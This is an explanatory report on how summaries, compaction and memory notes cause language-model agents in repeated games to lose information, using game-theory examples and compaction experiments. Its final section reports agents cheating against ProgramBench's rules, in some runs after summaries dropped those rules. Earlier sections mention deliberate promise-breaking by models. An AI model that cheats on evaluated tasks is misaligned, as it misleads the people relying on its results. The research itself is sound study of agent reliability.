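# Information Loss from Summaries and Notes in Multi-Round Games Between Language-Model Agents

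## How game-playing agents carry information from round to round

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also work as agents. A program describes a situation in text, the model replies with an action, and the program carries it out. Researchers have such agents bargain with each other, or play poker and board games, to study how they reason about opponents. In the later rounds of a long game, an agent often acts on a summary of what happened or on notes it wrote for itself. If the summary or notes omit a promise or misstate how an opponent played, the agent can make a bad move that looks like poor strategy.

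In the board game Diplomacy, for example, seven players command the great powers of Europe in 1901. Every's *AI Diplomacy* introduces a version for language models, with a negotiation phase, in which players exchange messages, and an order phase, in which they all secretly submit moves for their armies and fleets. Each unit has strength 1, a neighboring unit can add 1 by supporting it, and the stronger side wins. The game involves no luck, so a player who wants a defended province often needs an ally's help.

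Suppose a model playing Germany promises France that the German army in the Ruhr will support a French attack from Burgundy on Belgium, where an English army stands. Before the order phase, the program replaces the messages with a short summary that lists good relations with France, a threat from England and a single defender in Burgundy, but omits the promise. After reading it, the model sends the Ruhr army into Burgundy with support from Munich. The French attack on Belgium fails at 1 against 1, while the German attack succeeds at 2 against 1 and drives the French army out of Burgundy. France and anyone scoring the game will call this a betrayal.

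This game is fictional, but the shortening step is real. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that warns the model, as it summarizes the talks, that it will not see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders. The paper reports deliberate betrayals but does not trace any attack to a lost promise. The broken promise alone does not establish the cause. Memory loss is the part of the performance gap caused by information missing from what the agent could read, and use loss is the part caused by misusing information it could read. Use loss certainly happens, since *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* documents models breaking publicly announced promises in one-shot games, which have no earlier rounds to forget.

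### Six ways to supply the past

A model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developers' guide to the Claude models, describes the service as stateless by default, so every request has to include the whole conversation so far. The harness, which is the software around a model that builds its prompts, stores its memory and passes its moves to the game, supplies that conversation. In round 10, the agent has only the information about round 3 that the harness puts in the prompt. According to the guide, developers can also write the agent's earlier replies themselves, so those replies may not be genuine. The agent has no separate memory to check an account of its own promises against. Anthropic also offers, in beta, to store the conversation on its servers, but the model still depends just as much on that text.

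The simplest method would be to send the model the full record every round, but the model's context window limits how much text it can read at one time. The window is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) puts the windows of frontier models at 100,000 to 1 million tokens. Long before a conversation reaches that limit, it becomes slower and more expensive to process, and, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, response quality declines. Designers therefore shorten the record in one of several ways.

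| Method | Who writes it | When | What becomes of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | The harness appends each message unchanged | Every turn | The agent reads it |
| Recent window | The harness, by a fixed rule | Every turn | Older messages leave the agent's view; the harness may keep or delete them |
| Harness-computed table | Ordinary code, from the game log | Every round | The log survives; the agent sees only the table |
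| Compaction | A model, usually the agent's own | Near a size limit, or on request | It leaves the agent's view; some harnesses keep a copy |
| Reflection summary | The agent | After a round or game | It may stay in view for a while, or survive only in the logs |
| Memory file | The agent | During play or between rounds | Past rounds may survive in logs; an overwritten note is gone unless the harness saved it |

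Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, used a full transcript in one arm of an experiment on a repeated traffic game, in which each player picks a route and does worse when it is congested. The model read the instructions, its own earlier replies and a message with the results of each round. To learn what an agent loses with a shorter record, an experimenter can give the same agent the same decision with the complete transcript, which this report calls a full-history control.

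A recent window keeps only the end of the transcript. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a developer recipe the company has since archived, defines a turn as a user message and everything that follows it until the next user message. Its code keeps the last N turns and deletes everything earlier from both the prompt and its own store. The recipe warns that an agent can then seem to "forget" promises halfway through a session. Game harnesses use windows too. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), the negotiating model receives the current board and the previous turn's dialogue and orders. A three-player game by the developer lechmazur drops older conversation from the prompt but keeps the full record of moves.

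When the harness computes a table of past rounds, its designer chooses what to keep before the game starts. Goodyear and colleagues use the term "summary" for a cumulative record of every round's outcomes, usually set out as a table. They varied whether it covered everyone's routes or only the agent's own, and whether it gave the payoff or the regret, meaning how much higher the payoff from the best route would have been. If the code is right, such a table has no wrong entries, but it omits anything its designer did not think to include. For example, a table of routes and payoffs does not record what an agent promised.

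Compaction replaces the accumulated record with a shorter text, usually a summary the model writes, so that the run can continue. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) contrasts it with truncation, which throws earlier interactions away and puts nothing in their place. Cim and colleagues give the basic step as

$$\hat{H}_t = \mathrm{LLM}_{\mathrm{compact}}(H_t \oplus p_c)$$

When the history $H_t$ grows past a threshold, the harness adds an instruction $p_c$ to summarize it and sends both to a model. The summary $\hat{H}_t$ then replaces the history. The evaluation tool described in *Compaction*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), does this by default at 90% of the context window and can use a different, cheaper model to write the summary. The tool changes only the model's input and keeps the full history, so a researcher can later compare the summary with the original. Anthropic lets developers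 keep the latest turns word for word and summarize only the older ones. OpenAI returns an encrypted item not intended for human reading, which makes it hard for an outsider to check directly whether the summary preserved a promise.

A window drops the oldest facts, while compaction drops those the summarizer judges unimportant. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that this judgment may not match what the agent will need later, and that nobody can detect the errors from the compacted text alone. Cim and colleagues ran compaction ten times on identical histories with identical prompts and got summaries that differed in length and content, so two copies of an agent in the same position could enter the next round with different summaries of the same history. Compaction can also drop explicit rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), the first summary of a programming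 task already omitted about one of three rules against cheating.

Long games need more than one compaction, and then the summarizer starts to summarize summaries. An early formal statement comes from Lan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation*, whose agents played Avalon, a game of secret teams. Their memory in round $t$ was

$$M_t = \langle \mathrm{SMR}(M_{t-1}),\ (R_t^{p_1}, \ldots, R_t^{p_6}, I_t) \rangle$$

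Here $R_t^{p_i}$ is what player $i$ said in round $t$, $I_t$ is what the game's host said, SMR is a call to the model with a summarization prompt, and the angle brackets simply join the pieces of text. The agent thus had the current round verbatim and everything earlier in summary. Written out for round 3, the memory is

$$M_3 = \langle \mathrm{SMR}(\langle \mathrm{SMR}(M_1),\ \text{round } 2\rangle),\ \text{round } 3\rangle$$

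An accusation from round 1 has passed through two summaries by round 3, and four by round 5 if the game lasts that long. Because SMR reads only the previous memory, a fact that one summary drops cannot return unless a player repeats it.

The 2023 system ran on gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, and the players' long replies overflowed the model's input limit. Far fewer Avalon games would exceed the context windows of 2026, but agents still nest their summaries. *RECAP* (2026) describes the same pattern in current agents, which summarize the previous summary along with the newer steps at each later compaction.

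A reflection summary is the agent's written account, made after a round or game, of what happened and what it learned. Agents may write one for reasons other than a shortage of space. After a game, Lan and colleagues' agents drew three strategic suggestions from the history and merged them into their strategy for the role they had played. The prompt instructed them to write role names in place of particular players so that the advice would apply to other games, which meant deliberately leaving out who had done what. *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (Duffy, 2025) describes private diaries in which the models set out their goals and reflected on past moves and negotiations. The system then generated summaries of each turn from those diaries for the players to read, so an agreement could reach a player as a summary of a diary entry.

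A memory file holds notes that an agent writes, rewrites and rereads across rounds or sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude commands to create, edit, rename and delete such files, and automatically adds an instruction to assume that the context window "might be reset at any moment". The poker agents of Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, have a simpler version, a notebook of at most 16,000 characters. After each hand the harness shows the agent an anonymized summary $\sigma(h_t)$ of hand $h_t$, and the agent either rewrites the notebook or leaves it alone:

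$$M \leftarrow \mathrm{LLM}(M, \sigma(h_t)) \ \text{ if the agent chooses to update; otherwise } M \text{ stays as it is}$$

Unlike the Avalon memory, the notebook has no verbatim part. The agent writes its notes from the harness's summary of the hand, and anything it leaves out is missing when the next hand begins. Harnesses can also combine methods. Shortly before compaction, UK AISI's tool warns the model to save important facts to files. It then clears the saved content from the message history, so the model has to rely on the files for those facts.

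### What can go missing, and what can go wrong

Game state is everything about the past and present that affects which move is best. The three kinds that matter most in the experiments on language-model agents are commitments (statements to another player about one's own future action), opponents' behavior, and resource counts. A summary or set of notes can fail on any of these by omission (leaving out a fact in the record) or distortion (including something the record contradicts or does not support).

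Germany's lost promise to France was an omission. A distortion would be subtler. For example, Italy might offer to stay out of Tyrolia if Austria withdraws a fleet, but Austria's summary records the offer as an unconditional promise. Austria then leaves its border open without withdrawing the fleet. Some distortions start as the summarizer's own ideas. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts and found that most include instructions to record decisions and next steps as well as facts. After compaction, the agent cannot distinguish a plan the summarizer invented from a fact the environment established. For example, "France will support us in Belgium" may record an agreement or only a hope.

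Notes often understate or overstate an opponent's tendencies. Suppose a poker player has made a large final bet and then shown a bluff in two of twenty hands. If the notes omit this, the agent folds to the third bluff. If they say the player "always bluffs", the agent calls large bets with weak cards and loses chips. Errors in resource counts are more clear-cut. If a buyer with a budget of 100 has spent 60 over three deals, a summary that lists the deals without their prices leaves the buyer unable to work out how much remains. If the summary gives the remaining budget as 60 instead of 40, the buyer may make an offer it cannot honor.

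A window that copies messages word for word can lose information only by omitting it, but a summary written by a model can also introduce false facts. OpenAI's recipe warns that once a false fact enters the summary, it can keep misdirecting the agent in later turns.

An error or omission in an agent's notes matters less when the harness supplies the same fact from another source. In Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy harness, the prompt for each set of orders contains the current position of every unit, the owner of every supply center, the possible moves and a history of past orders, all from the game engine. A diary that puts a Turkish fleet in the wrong sea therefore does limited damage, because the correct location is in the same prompt. Promises from earlier turns have no such backup. They reach the agent only through its summary, its diary and a label for each rival on a five-step scale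 from enemy to ally, and a label such as "friendly" does not specify which province the two powers agreed on, or for which season. The order history can show that an army entered Burgundy, but not that its owner had promised to keep out. Poker Arena's harness similarly supplies the cards and the current hand's betting at every decision, but information about how an opponent played ten hands ago survives only if the agent wrote it down.

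### The games

In repeated negotiation, two or more agents exchange messages and offers about a price or a division of goods, usually without knowing what the deal is worth to the other side. They may bargain over several rounds, or meet again for new deals. Offers, concessions and promises exist only in the conversation unless the harness keeps a ledger of them.

The prisoner's dilemma is much simpler. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the iterated game, the same pair plays many rounds, so each player can reward or punish the other's past choices. A table with one row per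 round can record every move.

Poker experiments mostly use no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear in three stages. Players can bet up to all their chips before the first stage and after each stage. A player wins by having the best five-card hand or by being the only one who hasn't folded. A single hand reveals little about an opponent, so memory is useful for tracking patterns across many hands.

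A Diplomacy player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centers. Every power starts with three units except Russia, which has four. A unit can move, support another unit, or hold its position, and a fleet can also carry an army across the sea. The rules don't require players to keep their promises.

In hidden-role games, also called social deduction games, a minority of players secretly work against the rest. In Werewolf, the werewolves kill a player each night, and each day the survivors debate and vote out one player. In Avalon, no one is eliminated. Players in the six-player game vote on small teams for a series of quests, and two evil players can secretly make a quest fail. Three failures win the game for the evil side. Three successes win it for the good side, unless the evil players then identify Merlin, the good player who knows who they are. Votes and quest results give some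 hard evidence, but most of the rest is talk, so a player who wants to catch a liar on the third day needs to know what that person claimed on the first.

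## What a summary must keep for good play: theory and a worked example

An agent does not need to remember everything that happened in a game, only what would change its next moves. To make this exact, let $H$ be the full history up to some decision and $S$ the summary or notes that the agent reads instead. $V^*(H)$ is the average payoff, from that point on, of the best possible player who has read $H$. $V^*(S)$ is the same for the best possible player who has read only $S$. The actual agent, reading $S$, gets $V(\text{agent}, S)$. Its shortfall from best play then splits into two parts:

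$$V^*(H) - V(\text{agent}, S) = \underbrace{V^*(H) - V^*(S)}_{\text{memory loss}} + \underbrace{V^*(S) - V(\text{agent}, S)}_{\text{use loss}}$$

Use loss depends on the model, but memory loss depends only on the game and the text, so a better model reading the same summary does not reduce memory loss.

### One summary, two opponents

Suppose an agent has played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and 20 rounds remain. Its summary of the first ten is "The opponent cooperated in 7 of 10 rounds." At least two kinds of player fit that description. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the agent did in the round before, so it may have defected three times in retaliation. A random player cooperates 70% of the time, whatever the agent does. The full record might look like this, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

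| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C |
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |

The opponent defects only in rounds right after the agent does. A random player who defected three times in ten rounds would have a 1 in 120 chance of defecting in exactly those rounds. The record is therefore almost enough to identify the opponent as tit-for-tat, but the summary contains none of this evidence.

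The opponent's strategy determines whether always cooperating or always defecting earns more over the next 20 rounds. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 3 points a round, or 60 in total. Always defecting earns 5 points once and then 1 in each of the other 19 rounds, or 24 in total. Against the random player, always cooperating earns an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points a round, or 42 in total. Always defecting earns an average of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 points a round, or 76 in total.

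| Plan for the last 20 rounds | Against tit-for-tat | Against the random player | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 60 | 42 | 51 |
| Always defect | 24 | 76 | 50 |
| Whichever suits the known type | 60 | 76 | 68 |

If the two types are equally likely, an agent that knows which one it faces earns 68 points on average. An agent with only the summary does best by cooperating, which earns 51 on average. It loses 17 points, a quarter of the informed agent's score, because of what the summary left out, not because it misused what it read. Someone who watched it cooperate for 20 rounds with a player who ignores its moves would probably call it naive.

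A better summary need not be longer. "The opponent defected only right after I did" would recover nearly all of the 17 points.

These figures cover only plans that repeat one move for 20 rounds, and a player who adapts would recover part of the difference. For example, the agent could defect once, cooperate once and watch the replies. Tit-for-tat will cooperate and then defect. If the agent sees that pattern it cooperates for the remaining 18 rounds, and otherwise it defects. This plan earns 59 against tit-for-tat and about 68 against the random player, who produces the same pattern by chance 21% of the time. The average is about 63, so a two-round test recovers 12 of the 17 points. (An agent that knows when the game ends could also gain 2 points by defecting against tit-for-tat in the final round.)

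Forgetting therefore does less harm when the agent has time to relearn what it forgot and can do so easily. It can relearn another player's habit by watching later play, but later play may not reveal a forgotten promise. Germany could ask France what Germany had promised about Belgium, but France would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Why less text can still mean better play

Memory loss cannot be negative if the opponents are fixed, meaning that their strategies do not depend on what the agent remembers. Take the best plan for a reader of $S$. A player who has read $H$ could write the same summary, put the record away and follow the same plan, so $H$ is worth at least as much as $S$. In symbols, with $u(a,H)$ for the payoff of plan $a$ after history $H$,

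$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a u(a,H) \mid S\big] \ \ge\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,H) \mid S\big]$$

In the example, the left side is 68 and the right side is 51. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) prove the corresponding result for a lone player who plays optimally. Perfect memory never lowers that player's payoff, because the player can always ignore what it remembers.

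The inequality holds on average over all the histories that $S$ could summarize. For a single history, a summary that leaves out a coming attack can make the position look better than it is.

False entries complicate the split. The best possible reader of $S$ knows how often the summarizer makes things up and discounts its statements accordingly. An agent that believes a false note earns less than that reader, and the formula counts the difference as use loss, even though the agent could not have checked the note. In an experiment, it makes more sense to correct the false entry and count whatever the agent then gains as loss caused by the notes.

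None of this means that a real agent plays better with the full record. The effect of cutting the text is

$$V(\text{agent},S) - V(\text{agent},H) = \big(\text{use loss with } H - \text{use loss with } S\big) - \text{memory loss}$$

Suppose the agent in the example handles a long transcript poorly and earns only 45 of the available 68, but earns 48 of the available 51 when it reads the summary. Its score rises by 3 even though the summary left out information worth 17. Such a drop in use loss is plausible because longer prompts tend to lower response quality. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell when the relevant fact was in the middle of a long text.

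The same formula covers forgiveness. An agent that forgets an old defection may start cooperating again and do better. An agent with the full record could also have forgiven the defection, so the improvement comes from a smaller use loss.

### How much a summary has to hold

*KVMem* (2026) describes the general problem. Compaction can turn two different histories into the same text, $C(H_1) = C(H_2)$, and a model that reads only that text cannot recover the difference. This loss hurts a player only when the two histories call for different moves, as with the two opponents above.

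The summarizer has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which difference will matter. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as a game. A condenser reads the record and writes a message of at most $B$ bits. Then a question arrives, and an interpreter has to answer it from the message alone. In an agent, the condenser is the model call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is the later call that reads it. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest $B$ that keeps the error rate below a given level equals the problem's one-way communication complexity, which is the number of bits that someone holding the record would have to send to someone holding the question if no reply were possible.

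So the required length depends on the questions the summary must answer as well as on the record. One bit is enough to record whether the opponent is tit-for-tat or the random player. But if the opponent could have played any sequence of moves, the summary needs $n$ bits after $n$ rounds for the agent to always answer "What did the opponent do in round $i$?" correctly. *You don't need long context* (2026) makes a similar point with an agent that keeps tossing coins. If its summaries have a fixed maximum length, it will eventually lose some outcomes and fail when it needs one of them. The paper concludes that long tasks may need access to the history, but do not need all of it in the context at once.

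The length of the record doesn't reliably predict how much compaction will hurt performance. In *CompAct-Bench*, the text to compact grew steadily during search, coding and workspace tasks, but later compactions were associated with worse performance only in search, while performance in coding improved. A likely reason is that some progress survives as changes to the environment, such as edited files, while other information exists only in the history. In Diplomacy, the board preserves the results of earlier moves, but old promises exist only in the history.

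Real summarizers can also lose far more information than their size requires. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a context containing 15,000 items and told it that it would later be asked only whether a given item was among them. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure that answers such questions with occasional false positives, made far fewer errors. Using a control experiment, they traced the service's errors to information lost in compaction. Few games involve close to 15,000 separate facts, so this result does not predict how well a summary of ten rounds would do.

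One solution is to keep the full log and write a new summary for each decision, once the question is known. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that this would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes per question with Claude Fable 5, given 800,000 tokens of history and a 100,000-token summary. Most game logs are much shorter. Reading a 20,000-token log would cost 20 cents at the same prices, so this approach would be affordable in many game harnesses.

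### Forgetful players in game theory

Game theorists represent what a player knows with information sets, which are groups of positions the player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. When an agent acts on a summary, all histories that lead to the same prompt belong to one information set.

Harold Kuhn introduced the condition of perfect recall in 1953. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's *Characterizations of Perfect Recall* quotes his definition, under which the rules allow each player "to remember everything he knew at previous moves" and every choice made there. Formally, if two positions are in the same information set for a player, that player's earlier information sets and actions must form the same sequence in both. The "7 of 10" summary breaks this condition because the agent once knew the order of the moves and no longer does.

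Perfect recall matters because much of standard game theory assumes it. Kuhn showed that, with perfect recall, choosing a complete plan at random before the game is equivalent to randomizing separately at each decision. Without it the equivalence fails, because a player who picks a plan by tossing a coin has to remember how the coin landed. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) gives a two-player game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, that has no equilibrium when forgetful players randomize separately at each decision. The textbook equilibrium is therefore not always a fair standard for an agent that works from notes.

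The best-known puzzle about forgetting comes from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver cannot remember whether one has already gone by. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the expected payoff is

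$$4p(1-p) + p^2$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. A driver with a working memory gets 4.

Under the plan to continue with probability 2/3, the driver reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so on reaching an exit it seems reasonable to give a 60% chance to its being the first. With that belief, the best choice is to continue with probability 1/3. The paradox is that the driver now prefers a different plan despite having learned nothing unexpected and still wanting the same things. It arises only if the driver passes through the same information set twice, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness, and has no external aid such as a notepad.

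An agent can end up in the absentminded driver's position if its summary omits what it has already done. For example, a negotiator whose notes leave out a concession may offer it a second time. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) points out that a player who knows how many actions have taken place cannot be absentminded. A harness can therefore prevent this kind of forgetting by printing the move number in every prompt, though the agent can still forget what happened in earlier rounds.

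Berker and colleagues measure how much forgetting hurts by dividing the payoff with perfect recall by the payoff without it. For the driver, this ratio is 3. In another of their examples, a player sees one of $n$ equally likely options and has to name it twice, but forgets it after the first time. The player would always succeed with perfect recall, but has only a $1/n$ chance of success without it. An agent that reads its spending limit only in round 1 faces much the same problem.

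They also prove that forgetting lowers the payoff of a lone player who plays optimally only if the game involves absentmindedness or chance events. Otherwise the player can fix a complete plan in advance and infer its past moves from that plan. A language model that decides anew each round has no such plan.

Against an opponent whose moves depend only on the previous round, remembering earlier rounds does not improve a player's average score. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They showed that for every strategy with a longer memory, there is one that looks back only one round and produces the same average scores. Because the opponent does not react to older rounds, a player's reactions to them affect the opponent only as random variation in the player's moves would. The result requires that the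 same game, with the same moves and payoffs, repeats indefinitely. A player who remembers only one round can also hold the other's long-run average at any chosen level from 1 to 3 when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

This is consistent with the worked example, in which the record was worth 17 points even though neither opponent looks back more than one round. The theorem is about playing against a given strategy, and the agent in the example does not know which strategy it faces. Once it knows, it can forget the first ten rounds. Press and Dyson note that a player would have to play or simulate the game for some time to work out the equivalent short-memory strategy.

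Longer memories also help in simulations with many kinds of opponents. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) pitted 164 strategies against one another in simulated evolving populations. Sophisticated players with long memories beat many strategies that do well in two-player contests. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments among 195 strategies and found none that did well in all settings. If no strategy is safe everywhere, a player benefits from knowing who its opponent is.

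### When opponents respond to forgetting

Forgetting can benefit an agent if other players know that it forgets, because they may treat it differently. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice must decide whether to let an investment bot handle her money, starting with a free trial. If the bot cheats during the trial, Alice finds out and the relationship ends, but if it cheats afterward, it keeps everything. A bot that remembers whether the trial is over will behave until it ends and then steal. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest. A bot that cannot tell whether it is in the trial would be too likely to get caught if it cheated, so it cooperates both times. Alice then invests, and both of them do better.

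This does not conflict with the earlier proof, which held the other players' strategies fixed. Once Alice has decided to invest, the bot would still gain from getting its memory back. Forgetting helps only because Alice knows about it in advance. If the players in an experiment do not know about one another's memories and cannot guess, this benefit disappears, and an improvement from shorter text is more likely to reflect a smaller use loss.

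The effect of forgetting is less certain in bargaining. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) analyzes a game in which a proposer makes offers and an absentminded responder accepts or refuses them. With perfect recall, the proposer gets its preferred deal immediately. Absentmindedness adds an equilibrium in which the responder has some bargaining power and agreement may be delayed. The proposer's preferred deal is still an equilibrium, so forgetting makes a better result possible for the responder but doesn't guarantee it.

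Limits on memory can also undermine cooperation. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986), each player chooses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, to play the game forever. Each state prescribes a move and, given the opponent's move, the next state, so the states are the machine's only memory. Players care first about their average payoff, but between machines that earn the same they prefer the one with fewer states. Their choice of machine must remain optimal by this standard at every stage of the game.

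Suppose each machine cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Since neither ever defects, neither uses its punishment state. Each player can save memory by dropping that state, but then the other can defect without consequences. As a result, permanent cooperation is not a solution. The players either defect forever or settle into a cycle of taking turns exploiting each other. A summarizer would save memory in the same way if it deleted a threat because nobody had ever had to carry it out.

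The result changes if memory has a maximum size instead of a penalty for using more of it. When fully rational players know which round is the last, their only equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is to defect throughout. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that limiting the number of states can make cooperation possible in such a game, even with a limit as high as a million states for 100 rounds.

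Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, found conditions under which short memories lead players to nearly the best outcome. Two players repeat a game in which a single outcome is best for both. For example, each gets 2 if both choose left, 1 if both choose right, and 0 if they choose differently. Repetition alone does not keep them from settling on the right. Suppose each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton that reacts only to the last few moves, and does not rule out any automaton that always makes the same move. If the game is long enough and the chance small enough, every equilibrium without randomization gives both players close to the best payoff. A player can risk experimenting to find out what the other will do, because no automaton of this kind can punish a move forever.

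These conditions are narrow. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet them, because each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates. Also, only the automata that the players consider possible have short memories, while the players themselves remember everything. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that deleting an agent's history will make it more cooperative. Thomadsen and Bhardwaj, in *Cooperation in games with forgetfulness*, studied players who do forget and found that forgetting can hinder or help cooperation. It can make it harder to punish a player who breaks an arrangement, but under some conditions it makes very severe punishments possible.

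### Four comparisons that separate the losses

A researcher can calculate $V^*(H)$ and $V^*(S)$ directly when opponents are as simple as tit-for-tat. Nobody can do that for Diplomacy or an open-ended negotiation, so researchers have to change what an agent reads and see how its play changes. Experiments on negotiation and on agents' own notes do this in several ways. The invented Diplomacy game, in which Germany's summary omitted its promise to support France and Germany attacked Burgundy instead, illustrates what each comparison can establish.

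If Germany supports France when the full-history control gives it all the messages, the shortened record probably contributed to the attack. But the control also makes the prompt longer, so the difference in payoff equals the memory loss minus any extra use loss from the longer text. If longer text is harder to use, the control understates memory loss, and the two effects may cancel out.

*RevengeBench* (2026), which has agents work out a program's strategy by experimenting with it, makes this comparison. GPT-5 worked on two games with its old observations either complete or summarized. Summaries cut the median context from 55,000 characters to about 30,000 or less, and GPT-5's results differed by well under one standard deviation. The summaries may have kept everything that mattered, or they may have lost something but made up for it by being easier to read. With three targets and two runs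 on each per condition, the comparison could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Adding only the missing fact to a summary avoids most of the problem with length. The researcher adds one sentence to Germany's summary: "You promised to support France's attack on Belgium." If Germany then keeps its word, the missing sentence explains Germany's original attack. If Germany still attacks, the cause probably lies in how the model used what it read. The attack might also be the best move, in which case Germany broke its promise but did not play worse. Because the added sentence also draws attention to its subject, a fair test needs a version with an equally prominent but irrelevant sentence.

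Whole games give noisy evidence about the effect of memory, because they diverge after the first different move, and luck and the other players' reactions then also affect the result. A researcher can instead save the position just before Germany submits its orders and replay that one decision many times with different memories: all the messages, the original summary, other summaries of the same messages, or nothing. Cim and colleagues got different summaries from identical histories, so it is worth testing several. If Germany attacks with some summaries and not with others, its apparent character depends partly on which one it got. A replay covers only one decision, so the researcher has to play the game on from there to learn how much the decision hurt Germany.

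Editing a single note tests whether the agent relies on a particular line. The researcher changes "France kept its promise in the spring" to "France broke its promise in the spring" in Germany's notes and changes nothing else. If Germany's orders change, the line affects its decision. If they do not, Germany may be ignoring the note, may have the same information from another part of the prompt, or may have good reason to make the same move either way. Correcting a false note in the same way shows how much harm the error did. Planting an error shows only how it would affect the agent's play, so researchers must check real summaries against the records they replaced to find out how often such errors occur.

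## Direct checks of what summaries drop

The most direct way to find out what summaries lose is to compare them with the records they replaced. Researchers have done this mostly for coding and research tasks, in which an agent works alone and has no opponent. The percentages they found may not hold for games, because game logs are usually shorter than the histories in these studies and another player may bring up a promise that the summary left out. The results are more useful as a guide to which kinds of information summaries tend to lose.

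### Rules disappear while scores hold steady

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on three benchmarks, all in the coding harness OpenCode. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce machine-learning papers. In ProgramBench, they rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, they train a small language model to do better on a test. The harness compacted the history once it reached a set length, which the researchers varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

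They also compared five compaction methods at the lowest threshold. By default, the model summarized its own work. The alternatives were to clear old tool outputs as well, to save the full history in a file the agent could open, to remove the model's earlier reasoning before it wrote the summary, or to have a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary. None clearly beat the default. Even saving the full history did not help, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 with that method. Haiku's summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6.

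Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have context windows of about a million tokens, and their scores barely changed with the compaction threshold. GPT-5.4 did about as well compacting 15 times per run as compacting twice. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 and above, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Gemini rarely compacted, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of compaction.

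Compaction can drop rules from the ProgramBench prompt, although it seems to barely affect the scores of the models with the largest windows. The prompt gives three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. They appear only once, so they stay in the agent's context after compaction only if the summary repeats them. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarization prompt called for "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". Claude Sonnet 5 judged which rules were missing. A human who labeled 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with it, and when they disagreed, the model had usually been more lenient.

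| Model | Rules dropped per summary (of 3) | Summaries that dropped all 3 | Compactions per run at 160,000 tokens, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% | 5 |

A rule dropped from one summary does not return in later ones, so losses accumulate, as they do in the nested Avalon summaries. But the models that drop the most rules also compact most often, so they probably wrote most of the later summaries. For any single model, the loss may therefore grow more slowly than the average does.

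It is less clear that the missing rules changed what the agents did. The researchers took runs with no cheating before the first compaction and checked each rule after each summary. Agents later broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%), a difference that could easily be chance. In 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, it began cheating before any compaction, so dropped rules cannot explain those cases.

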